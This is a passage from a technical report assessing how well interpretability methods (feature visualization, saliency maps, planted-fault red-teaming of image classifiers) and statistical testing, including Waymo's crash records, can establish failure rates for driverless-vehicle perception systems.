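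Random guessing would give 50% correct answers. Participants who saw no other images of what the unit responds to got 60% right, probably because guessing that the main object matters often works. Those who saw nine feature visualizations got about 67% right, and those who saw real photographs that strongly activate the unit did about as well. The simple rule of choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible gave 63%.

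The raw percentages make people look more knowledgeable than they are. If a participant knows the answer in a share d of cases and otherwise guesses among m options, the share of correct answers is

c = d + (1 − d)/m

With two options, 60% correct corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers and guessing the rest, and 67% to knowing 34%. Feature visualizations therefore helped, but even with them participants didn't know the answer about two-thirds of the time.

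People do better when they only have to distinguish a photograph that strongly activates a unit from one that doesn't. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants who saw synthetic images answered 82% of these questions correctly. Those who saw real photographs were more accurate, faster and more confident.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated this kind of test with more than 1,900 participants, nine networks and 767 units (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, 2023). For every network, people got about 80% right with real photographs as references and did worse with synthetic images. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million, but none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet,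 the oldest design. Current driving models use newer architectures, but these results give no reason to expect their units to be easier to understand.

Those scores came from the photographs that activated each unit most and least. For two of the networks, the researchers also used less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were real photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. This fits the theorem that a unit's extremes do not determine its behaviour in between. The drop matters for a detector because a pedestrian it narrowly misses may activate its units only moderately.

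### Recovering planted faults

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in an image classifier by altering or relabelling a small share of its training images. For example, the classifier learned to label almost any picture containing a certain smiley face as a bullfrog. Its accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

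They then used nine methods to generate or select images that trigger each wrong answer, and asked 1,000 people to identify the cause from eight options. Each method had its own group of 100 people, and another 100 saw the images from all nine methods.

Guessing among the eight options would give 12.5% correct answers. With any single method, people identified at most half of the faults on average, which by the formula above corresponds to knowing at most about 43% of the answers. The combination of all methods did best, but its lead was not statistically significant.

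Participants had help that an inspector of a new network would not have. They knew there was a fault, their images targeted the affected class, and the list of possible answers included the correct one. Casper and colleagues add that planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than real ones. On the other hand, the participants could not experiment with the network. The sample was also small, with only twelve faults.

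No method worked for the four faults triggered by a change of style, such as giving the whole picture the texture of elephant skin. The blurred background in the dog study was also hard to find. A viewer can't easily point to either change as an object. Many of the conditions that worry the delivery vehicle's engineers, including dusk, rain and low sun, are similar.

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods, without human participants, on images that contained the planted patches. Most were little or no better than a simple edge detector at marking the patch. The methods in the survey needed no images containing the fault, which is an important advantage when nobody knows what the fault is.

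### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

In medicine, experts can mark where the evidence in an image is. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten common conditions. All seven located the conditions less accurately than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was the best of the seven, according to a summary in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*.

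Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on conditions that were small or had complex shapes, and that it did better when the network was more confident. If the same is true of obstacle detection, the maps will be least precise when the detector is unsure about a distant pedestrian, which is when an engineer most needs them.

When a map misses the diseased area, the network may have relied on something irrelevant, or the network may be sound and the map may misrepresent it. A radiologist can see that the map highlights the wrong area but can't tell which of these is the reason. The study is therefore good evidence against using such maps to confirm individual diagnoses, but it doesn't show how often doctors would catch a network's errors with them.

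In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, the visual impression of heatmaps conflicted with a measurement. On chest X-rays, Grad-CAM and several similar methods produced heatmaps that looked more focused and easier to explain than those of other methods. The paper then revealed the parts of each image that a map ranked highest and recorded the network's prediction score. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than the 0.683 from revealing random parts. The paper concludes that this measure should be used with caution, which may be right, but the maps may also have looked better than they were.

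### Explanations of game-playing agents

Games allow a stricter test, because researchers can change the situation and see whether an explanation still holds. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) first reviewed 11 papers on game-playing agents to see how often others had done this. They found 46 claims that relied on saliency maps, and only 3 had further experimental evidence. For one of the three, that evidence was saliency maps from additional games.

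The first test used Breakout, in which skilled players knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps often light up at the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. To test this, the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, expecting it to stay bright if the explanation was right. Instead, its brightness changed with its position, and mirroring the whole scene did not produce a mirrored map. These results refute the idea that the agent had learned a general rule about tunnels, although it may still have learned to use one in a familiar place.

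In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's character. The researchers changed the score in several ways, such as resetting it to zero at intervals or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by very different amounts depending on the change, while the score's brightness in the maps followed almost the same course each time. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but gave little indication of how changing it would affect the agent's performance.

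The third test checked an impression the researchers had formed while watching the maps, that enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player. The impression was mostly wrong. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and brightness was weak and differed in direction from one enemy to another. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away, the brightness hardly changed.

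### Expectations, chosen examples and false alarms

People tend to notice and remember evidence that fits what they already believe, which is called confirmation bias. In Amidar, a sensible player watches nearby enemies, so a few frames in which a nearby enemy is bright seem to confirm that the agent does too, and the other frames are easy to forget. The delivery vehicle's engineers want their detector to respond to pedestrians, so they are likely to accept a bright patch near a pedestrian as a success without checking whether it lies on her body or on the stripes under her feet.

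Some interpretations of saliency maps can't be shown to be wrong. Atrey and colleagues quote a claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and point out that it is unclear what observation could contradict this. Similarly, if a map is bright on a pedestrian, an engineer can say that the detector recognizes people, and if it is bright on the road beside her, the same engineer can say that the detector uses context. Unless engineers decide beforehand what a bad map would look like, they can interpret any map as evidence that the detector works.

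Choosing which maps to show makes faults even harder to find. Suppose the detector relies on painted stripes in 5% of images, and the engineers have 1,000 maps, about 50 of which mark the stripes. If the engineers choose the 12 clearest maps for a presentation, they may well leave out all 50 without intending to mislead anyone. Random selection is better, but 12 random maps still have a 54% chance of including none that mark the stripes. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the engineers need 59 random maps, and someone then has to notice the marked stripes.

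A record of faults found also means little without a false-alarm rate, the share of sound networks in which an inspector reports a fault. Suppose two engineers each inspect 20 faulty networks and 20 sound ones, and both correctly object to 16 of the faulty ones. If the first also objects to 2 of the sound networks, her objections are evidence of a fault. If the second objects to 16 of them, his aren't, because he objects equally often whether or not there is a fault. Published accounts of faults that someone found with a heatmap usually cover only faulty networks. Even in the survey by Casper and colleagues, every question involved a real fault, so the survey couldn't measure how often people see one in a sound network.

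### Training, protocols and real photographs

Experiments have so far found only small benefits from expertise. Defenders of inspection can object that crowdworkers are not engineers, and expertise should help, since only someone who knows the subject can judge whether a cue is legitimate. But in the test with covered photographs, the experts were two of the researchers who had designed it, and they scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers. In the 2020 experiment, real photographs helped both experts and lay people more than synthetic images did.

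These experts knew the task well but not each unit. None of the studies tested people who had spent months with one network and could run their own experiments on it, as the researchers who edited the CoinRun agent could. Such people may find many more faults, but the evidence here is not enough to estimate how many.

Trained specialists also disagree with one another, as when pathologists count dividing cells in tissue samples to help judge how aggressive a tumour is. Bertram, Aubreville and Donovan, in *Computer-assisted mitotic count using a deep learning–based algorithm improves interobserver reproducibility*, report that pathologists' counts were more consistent and more accurate when a network helped them. An engineer who checks a network's outputs by eye may be less consistent than the network.

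A fixed protocol guards against bias better than experience alone. Adebayo and colleagues advise people who suspect a visible shortcut to choose images that contain it and to compute the maps for the class that the shortcut favours. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing down which objects are supposed to matter, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and how it should therefore behave. Engineers can then change the scene and check whether it behaves that way. For the delivery vehicle, they might write the testable claim that the detector recognizes people by their bodies and should find them equally well with and without stripes on the road.

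The engineers could also test their inspectors the way the researchers tested their participants, by mixing in maps from networks with known faults and from networks believed to be sound, without telling them which are which. This would measure both hits and false alarms, but precise measurements would take many networks. An inspector who raises no false alarms on 20 sound networks could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The result would apply only to faults similar to those in the test.

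Of these remedies, replacing synthetic images with real photographs has the best experimental support. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study with a similar result, in which saliency maps helped people no more than the most similar training images did. But photographs can't reveal a fault involving something missing from the collection.

### Looking at outputs and grouping errors

Most of these experiments concern explanations. Looking at outputs is a simpler task, because a viewer only has to see whether an answer is wrong, not why. In *Performance evaluation of deep learning models for image analysis*, Bertram, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) discuss visual and statistical evaluation of networks that analyse pathology images. They conclude that the two have complementary strengths, and that combining them gives the most insight into a network's performance and sources of error. Their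 discussion of statistical evaluation covers the choice of test images, the quality of the reference labels, and the stability of a network's results. A person can't settle these questions by looking through a few outputs.

Software can make this kind of inspection more efficient by grouping errors before anyone looks at them. A common approach converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images have similar numbers. A program then looks for clusters where the network is often wrong, and a person tries to describe what the images in each cluster have in common. Domino, a tool that Casper and colleagues cite, searches for systematic errors using embeddings that represent images and text together, so it can also suggest descriptions.

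Suppose the delivery vehicle's detector misses 60 obstacles in 200,000 simulated encounters. The program puts 24 of the misses into one group, and an engineer sees that they all show people partly hidden behind parked vans. The engineers then count every encounter of this kind, including those in which the detector succeeded, and find 2,000. The detector missed 1.2% of these and 0.018% of the rest, so it was about 66 times as likely to miss a person partly hidden behind a van as another obstacle. Without this count, the engineers wouldn't know whether the detector is worse at detecting people behind vans or whether such encounters are just common in the simulation.

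It makes sense for the program to go through all the errors and for a person to describe what each group has in common. But a clustering program can group errors that have nothing important in common, and a person can usually think of a description for them anyway, so the engineers should test the description on new encounters. The tool also can't find a shortcut that works throughout the simulation, because the shortcut causes no errors there for it to group.

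A computer can also check the heatmaps. In industrial inspection, it can compare the regions that count as evidence for a defect with the regions the network responds to in general, and use the difference to flag products where the network may have missed a defect. This check does not depend on what a viewer expects to see, but it can also flag products without defects, so someone has to count these false alarms.

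## Can very low failure rates be measured, and do they hold in operation?

Grouping a detector's errors or measuring an inspector's false alarms only works if there are errors to count. The main objection to statistical testing is that, for the strictest safety targets, any feasible test will probably contain none. Another is that a measured rate describes the past and may no longer hold when the streets, the weather or the software change.

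### One failure in a billion missions

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such a test would take. Their example is a system that may fail in only one of a billion 10-hour missions. If failures occur at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is

μ = 10 / [−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹)] ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

If testers run n copies at once and replace any that fail, they wait μ/n hours on average for the first failure. That is more than a million years with one copy, and a million hours, or 114 years, with 10,000 copies. A single failure is also a poor basis for an estimate. Claiming the target with 95% confidence would require running the 10,000 copies for about 342 years without a failure.

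Whether the objection applies depends on the target failure rate. Butler and Finelli apply it to rates below one in 10 million hours, which they call ultrareliability. The tolerable rate for the driverless freight trains is exactly at this boundary, and demonstrating it would take 100 trains running day and night for 34 years without a dangerous failure. The delivery vehicle's detector is allowed to miss one obstacle per 1,000 hours, a rate 10,000 times higher, so about 3,000 hours of driving without a miss are enough to demonstrate it.

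Systems that rarely have to act are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month, and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the first failure should appear after 16 days of testing, even at one failure in a billion missions. Flight controls don't have this advantage because they process at least ten inputs a second, but the delivery vehicle's detector does. If a simulated encounter takes ten seconds, 29,956 of them take about 83 hours, although the result can then be no more accurate than the simulator.

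### Extrapolating from repaired faults

Developers might hope to shorten the test by extrapolating from how quickly a program improves. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failure rates of successive repaired versions and uses it to predict the rate of the latest one. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. As its developers removed six faults, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.11, 0.0026, 0.0021, 0.0012 and 0.00077. The fitted curve for the nth fault is

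ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415n

so each repair removes about three-quarters of the remaining failure probability. At ten inputs a second, the target of one failure in a billion missions requires a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the curve, the program would reach this after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The figures for five other programs ranged from about 50,000 to 680,000 years.

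Even these figures are optimistic, because most of the program's improvement came from the first few repairs. Each of the last three repairs reduced the failure probability by about a third. At that pace, the program would need around 65 more repairs. A growth curve is even harder to justify for a neural network, since retraining changes many weights at once and can cause new misses while fixing old ones.

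### What Littlewood and Strigini concluded

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* for a wider range of evidence, including redundancy and good engineering practice. Combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but they found that these would often still fall short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude.

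In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed limit on the reliability that engineers can demonstrate. Other researchers often cite them for one, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand. The reliability that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing, and cheaper computing has made much longer tests possible.

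Littlewood and Strigini also disagree with two responses engineers have had to the problem. Some engineers reject failure probabilities for software altogether. Others argue that regulators are right to certify a system by how carefully it was developed, since nobody can demonstrate the target. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another is already making a claim about which would lead to fewer accidents, and that such claims are naturally probabilistic. If the calculation shows little basis for confidence before deployment, they regard this as useful information.

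The remaining choices are to deploy the system with limited confidence, not to deploy it, or to set a less strict target, at least at first. Littlewood and Strigini consider setting a less strict target a political decision about acceptable risk. Driverless taxis, for example, entered service long before anyone could demonstrate how often they would be involved in a death.

### Miles without a death

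The best-known calculation for driverless cars is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the research organization RAND. It applies the zero-failure formula to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, which gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance, and would have to do so without a death. The table gives the paper's results for this and two harder tasks.

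| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

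The relative margin of error for a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x, so the 20% margin in the second row requires about 96 deaths. The mileage in the third row gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 20%. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be 50%.

A much safer fleet would take fewer miles to distinguish from human drivers, but it could still fail the zero-death test. With a death rate one-fifth of the human rate, it would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. The human rate also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

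Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot demonstrate a vehicle's safety before release by test driving alone. The table supports this for deaths, but much less for injuries and crashes.

### Waymo's record

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several US cities and publishes its mileage and crash rates. By June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. This took much less time than their fleet of 100 cars would have needed, but most of the evidence came from a public service, which exposed passengers and other road users to the risk while Waymo was still measuring it.

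The table compares Waymo's crash rates per million miles with its estimates for human drivers on similar streets.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These figures imply about 183 injury crashes, of which 3 were serious or fatal. The exact Poisson method that Waymo uses gives 95% intervals of 0.58–0.78 for injury crashes and 0.002–0.032 for serious or fatal ones. Both lie far below the human benchmarks. The count of serious crashes may be slightly too low, because Waymo classifies a case as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time.

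*Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is a separate analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

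This left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40) overall and 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) for crashes with injuries. Deciding which crashes people would report is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

The two analyses differ more for individual cities. The table shows crashes per million miles, with the human rate in brackets.

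| City | Waymo's analysis, injury crashes | Difference | IIHS, police-reportable crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 (1.95) | −71% | 1.10 (4.63) | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 (6.71) | −90% | 1.56 (2.40) | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 (2.49) | −65% | 1.16 (4.01) | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 (3.25) | −84% | 3.60 (3.48) | +3% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 (6.44) | −87% | not included | |

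The IIHS result for Austin comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with any rate from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. For San Francisco, 25 crashes give an interval of about 1.0 to 2.3 per million miles, just below the human rate.

The human benchmark can matter as much as the number of crashes. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found 1.27. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and counts only crashes that the police recorded. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports. Even against the IIHS benchmark, Waymo's own rate of 0.67 would be 47% lower, although Waymo's rate includes minor injuries that people might not report to the police. The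 advantage over human drivers therefore seems real, but its size is much less certain than the statistical intervals suggest.

### Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate for different numbers of fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles.

| Fatal crashes | Upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
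| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Even with no fatal crashes, the bound would be slightly above the national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. But that figure counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes. A collision between two cars that kills one person counts as one death but two vehicle involvements. A closer benchmark is the rate in the IIHS data, where human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's bound would be below this rate with zero or one fatal crash and slightly above it with two.

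NBC Bay Area described a San Francisco collision in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, and Boing Boing (2025) reported another, involving a Waymo, in Tempe, Arizona. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a law firm's web page, counts three fatal crashes by August 2026 and notes that nobody has proved what caused them. The page is a weak source, and some of the crashes may fall outside the 271.3 million miles.

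If all three count, the bound is 2.9, and Waymo can't claim a lower rate than human drivers. The count would not suggest that Waymo is more dangerous either, since human drivers at the IIHS rate would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

### Involvement and fault

All these rates count the crashes a vehicle was involved in, whether or not it caused them. If a speeding driver hits a stationary Waymo, the crash counts, although a better detector might not have prevented it. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS analysis, Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo was the main contributor in 5 and possibly in another 5. In the two-vehicle crashes, other drivers rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle twice.

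Crash involvement is still the better measure for comparing Waymo with human drivers, because the human figures also include drivers who were not at fault. Comparing all human crashes with only the 5 or 10 to which Waymo contributed would greatly exaggerate its advantage. A fair comparison by fault would also require judging fault in hundreds of thousands of human crashes.

Insurance claims are a partial substitute because they depend on who is liable. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles. The reduction was 90% when compared with drivers of recent car models.

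Counting crashes by involvement can also leave out crashes that a driverless car helped to cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data don't list untouched vehicles either.

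One crash can also count as two involvements. In November 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported a crash that involved two Waymos. If a crash like this killed someone, it would raise the number of fatal involvements from zero to two and the calculated bound from 1.1 to 2.3. The calculation would also be wrong, because it assumes that events are independent.

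None of these rates measures how often a car's perception system misses an obstacle, because most misses don't lead to a crash and many crashes have other causes.

### What an average can hide

Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, has criticized the use of aggregate figures to show that driverless cars are safe. He argues that some groups, such as pedestrians, can face a higher risk even when the average is low, and that a low average does not excuse behaviour that would count as negligent in a human driver.

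The IIHS results show that an average may be a poor guide to the rate for one group. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, but its rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times theirs. That figure is based on three crashes, with an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's longer record is more reassuring, with 9 injury crashes involving cyclists compared with the 65 expected from its benchmark.

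Even over many miles, crash rates can miss dangerous behaviour that rarely causes a crash. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that Austin's school district recorded several cases of Waymos illegally passing school buses. In January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Nobody was hurt, and the case does not appear in any crash rate. Federal investigators found that six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo, so human drivers did the same. But every Waymo runs similar software, so a fault can repeat across the fleet.

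Koopman's criticism limits what the crash rates can support without invalidating them. A low crash rate is evidence about average harm, but a claim about school buses requires separate counts of how often the cars meet a stopped bus and how often they pass it.

### Test images and real encounters

A failure rate measured in testing applies to later operation only if the test situations resemble those in use. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that in many domains nobody can select a representative set of test images, and that collecting more images does not solve the problem. They recommend examining how a model makes decisions instead of relying on accuracy. This might reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, but it would not measure the failure rate.

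The argument is strong for photographs gathered from the internet, because nobody knows how likely each kind of street scene was to be included. It is weaker for a company that records a random sample of its own vehicles' encounters, as the delivery company could do with a safety driver on board. That sample would represent the company's routes, but only for the season in which it was recorded.

A random sample of drives can still contain related encounters. Suppose the engineers collect the 29,956 encounters on drives of ten encounters each, and the correlation between misses on the same drive is 0.1. The usual correction for clustered samples divides the number of encounters by

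1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

This leaves the equivalent of about 15,800 independent encounters. With no misses, the upper bound would be about 1.9 in 10,000, almost twice the limit. The correlation is hard to estimate when there are few or no misses, so the engineers would do better to sample encounters from many different drives.

### New cities, roads and weather

If conditions change, the old rate can still provide a limit on the new one. Let Op be the operational profile in the test and Op′ the new profile. If no situation becomes more than R times as likely, then

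λ′ = ∫ I(x) · Op′(x) dx ≤ R · λ

For example, if the delivery vehicle's night encounters rise from 5% to 20% of the total, R is 4. The old rate was about 0.6 misses in 10,000, so the new rate can't exceed about 2.4 in 10,000. The actual new rate in that example was 2.1.

This only works for situations that the test could have included. If the vehicle has never driven in snow, R is infinite. Suppose snow makes up 1% of future encounters and the detector misses 2% of obstacles in it. Misses in snow alone then come to 2 per 10,000 total encounters, twice the limit. Waymo notes that the cities in its analysis have no appreciable snowfall, so its rates don't measure how its cars handle snow.

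Freeways were also outside the measured conditions. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). The order is consistent with the low crash rates on city streets, which couldn't have shown whether the cars were ready for freeway construction zones.

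The results from Atlanta are more favorable to Waymo. Waymo (2026) included the city in its analysis for the first time in June and said that its safety performance remained strong. By the end of that month, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there, with about 7 injury crashes. The 95% interval for the crash rate is 0.3 to 1.7 per million miles, far below the human benchmark of 6.44. There is hardly any evidence yet on serious injuries. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers at the benchmark rate for such crashes would have a 15% chance of having none over the same distance.

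Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies. Comparing companies is also difficult because only Waymo publishes detailed mileage. Cruise, another robotaxi company, had 41 driverless crashes that people might have reported to the police, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a comparable rate without its mileage.

### Simulated encounters

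Simulation can include snow and construction zones before a vehicle encounters them on the road, and importance sampling can make dangerous situations frequent enough to count. But as tests become longer, errors in the simulator matter more than the number of runs. Littlewood and Strigini cite the test equipment and the program that checks whether each result is correct as two sources of doubt.

Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the detector does or does not meet its limit, and sees a 5% chance that the simulator hides every miss. Even if a good detector always passed and a working simulator always exposed a bad one, a clean run would raise the assessor's confidence only to

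0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95%

Running more simulations can't raise this further. The engineers would have to test the simulator itself, for example by reproducing real encounters in which the detector is known to have failed.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids common human mistakes, but the study can't reveal kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause, because every case was based on a crash that human drivers had.

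### Software updates

A company that updates its software changes the system it is measuring. Waymo's published rates combine all its software versions. More than 80% of the miles were driven after 2024, so most come from recent versions, but the latest version may have driven only a small fraction of the total. Waymo argues that dividing the miles among versions would leave too few for statistical comparisons. It relies on a separate safety assessment before each release.

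Some evidence can carry over from one version to the next. With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor can count the old version's miles as evidence for the new one if they can justify believing that the new version is no worse. For a detector, engineers can also run the new version on recorded encounters. If the recordings represent the routes and the new version misses nothing in 29,956 independent encounters, it meets the limit without another 3,000 hours on the road.

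The developers must not have used the recordings to train or select the new version. If they try ten versions on the same recordings, each exactly at the limit and likely to miss different obstacles, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%, instead of the 5% that the test allows for a single version. Recordings also can't show how the whole vehicle behaves, because if the new version brakes earlier, the camera's next images will differ from the recorded ones.

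### Staged deployment and continued monitoring

Since some uncertainty will remain at release, Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence arrives. The delivery company could start with ten vehicles and safety drivers. If each vehicle met ten obstacles an hour and drove ten hours a day, the pilot would have 1,000 encounters a day and reach 29,956 in about a month. If an unknown fault caused 1 miss in 1,000, the pilot vehicles would miss one obstacle a day, compared with ten for the full fleet of 100.

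If a pilot has no misses in 30,000 encounters, the next stage could still have some, because the 95% upper bound on the miss rate allows an average of three in the next 30,000. A stage that adds new conditions also needs its own evidence, although run-time monitors can help to keep the vehicles within tested conditions.

Monitoring a large fleet can detect some problems quickly. Waymo's cars drove roughly 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that means about 11 injury crashes a month. If the company investigated every month with 18 or more, an unchanged rate would lead to an investigation by chance in about 4% of months. If an update doubled the rate, the company would have an 87% chance of noticing within a month.

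For fatal crashes, the same check would take more than five years, assuming an original rate of 1 per 100 million miles. Injury crashes can give early warning only if updates that make fatal crashes more common also make injury crashes more common. An update could reduce minor collisions at junctions while making a rare high-speed collision more likely, and the monthly count would then fall.

Outsiders need both crash reports and mileage to run even the monthly check, but the US government requires only the crash reports. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the results show that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and the institute calls for better federal monitoring. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location, separately for driverless and supervised operation. Outsiders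 could then check whether a city's crash rate had changed, but to attribute a change to a software update, they would also need to know which software each car was running.

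## How much can an inspection add to a reliability figure?

Test drives and crash records produce counts, from which engineers can calculate a rate. An inspection usually produces a judgment, for example that the saliency maps look fine. The delivery vehicle's engineers might hope to use this judgment in their reliability statement, perhaps to shorten the test of 29,956 encounters.

### Why inspection alone yields no rate

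The argument against relying on inspection alone has five steps:

1. A failure rate depends on a distribution of inputs, because it adds up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the network fails.
2. An inspection covers inputs that somebody chose, or synthetic images that push a unit to an extreme.
3. Two networks can look the same in the inspection and fail at different rates on other inputs.
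4. The result of an inspection is therefore compatible with many failure rates.
5. To derive one rate from it, engineers need additional premises about how they sampled the inputs and how often the inspector is wrong.

A defender of inspection can reply that engineers can supply these premises. If they measure the inspector's error rates, the inspection becomes a test.

This reply works well for outputs, because an inspector can watch a random sample of encounters from the delivery routes and count the misses. This is a statistical test with the inspector as the judge, and the engineers can correct for her errors. If she notices 90% of the misses, they need about 33,300 encounters without a reported miss instead of 29,956.

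Random sampling helps less with explanations. Suppose an inspector looks at saliency maps for a random sample of images and correctly finds that the detector uses painted stripes in 5% of them. This estimates how often the detector uses the stripes, but not how often it misses people as a result. The shortcut fails when someone crosses where there are no stripes, and how often that happens depends on the route. Suppose the detector misses half of these people. If they make up 1% of encounters on a route, the shortcut causes 50 misses in 10,000 encounters. If they make up 0.01%, it causes an average of 0.5, even though the maps could be the same for both routes.

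The theorem on feature visualization proves that different networks can produce similar pictures. In one of the classifiers that Geirhos and colleagues altered, all 512 units in a layer produced nearly the same picture but still functioned differently on photographs. Measured error rates would show how often pictures mislead inspectors about ordinary networks, but a rate measured on one group of networks applies to a new network only if it resembles that group.

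When an inspector's error rates have been measured, their verdict can give the probability that a network has a certain fault. Converting this into a failure probability also requires knowing how likely the fault was before the inspection and how often a network with the fault fails, and the inspection doesn't provide either number.

### A worked example

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a network relies on a shortcut. If it does, it fails 1 time in 100. If it doesn't, it fails 1 time in 100,000. The expected failure probability, averaged over the assessor's uncertainty, is

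0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0050

An inspector detects 60% of shortcuts and raises a false alarm for 20% of networks without one. These numbers are invented, and the detection rate is fairly generous by the standards of the experiments with planted faults. If the inspector finds nothing, the probability of a shortcut falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3

and the expected failure probability falls to about 0.0033.

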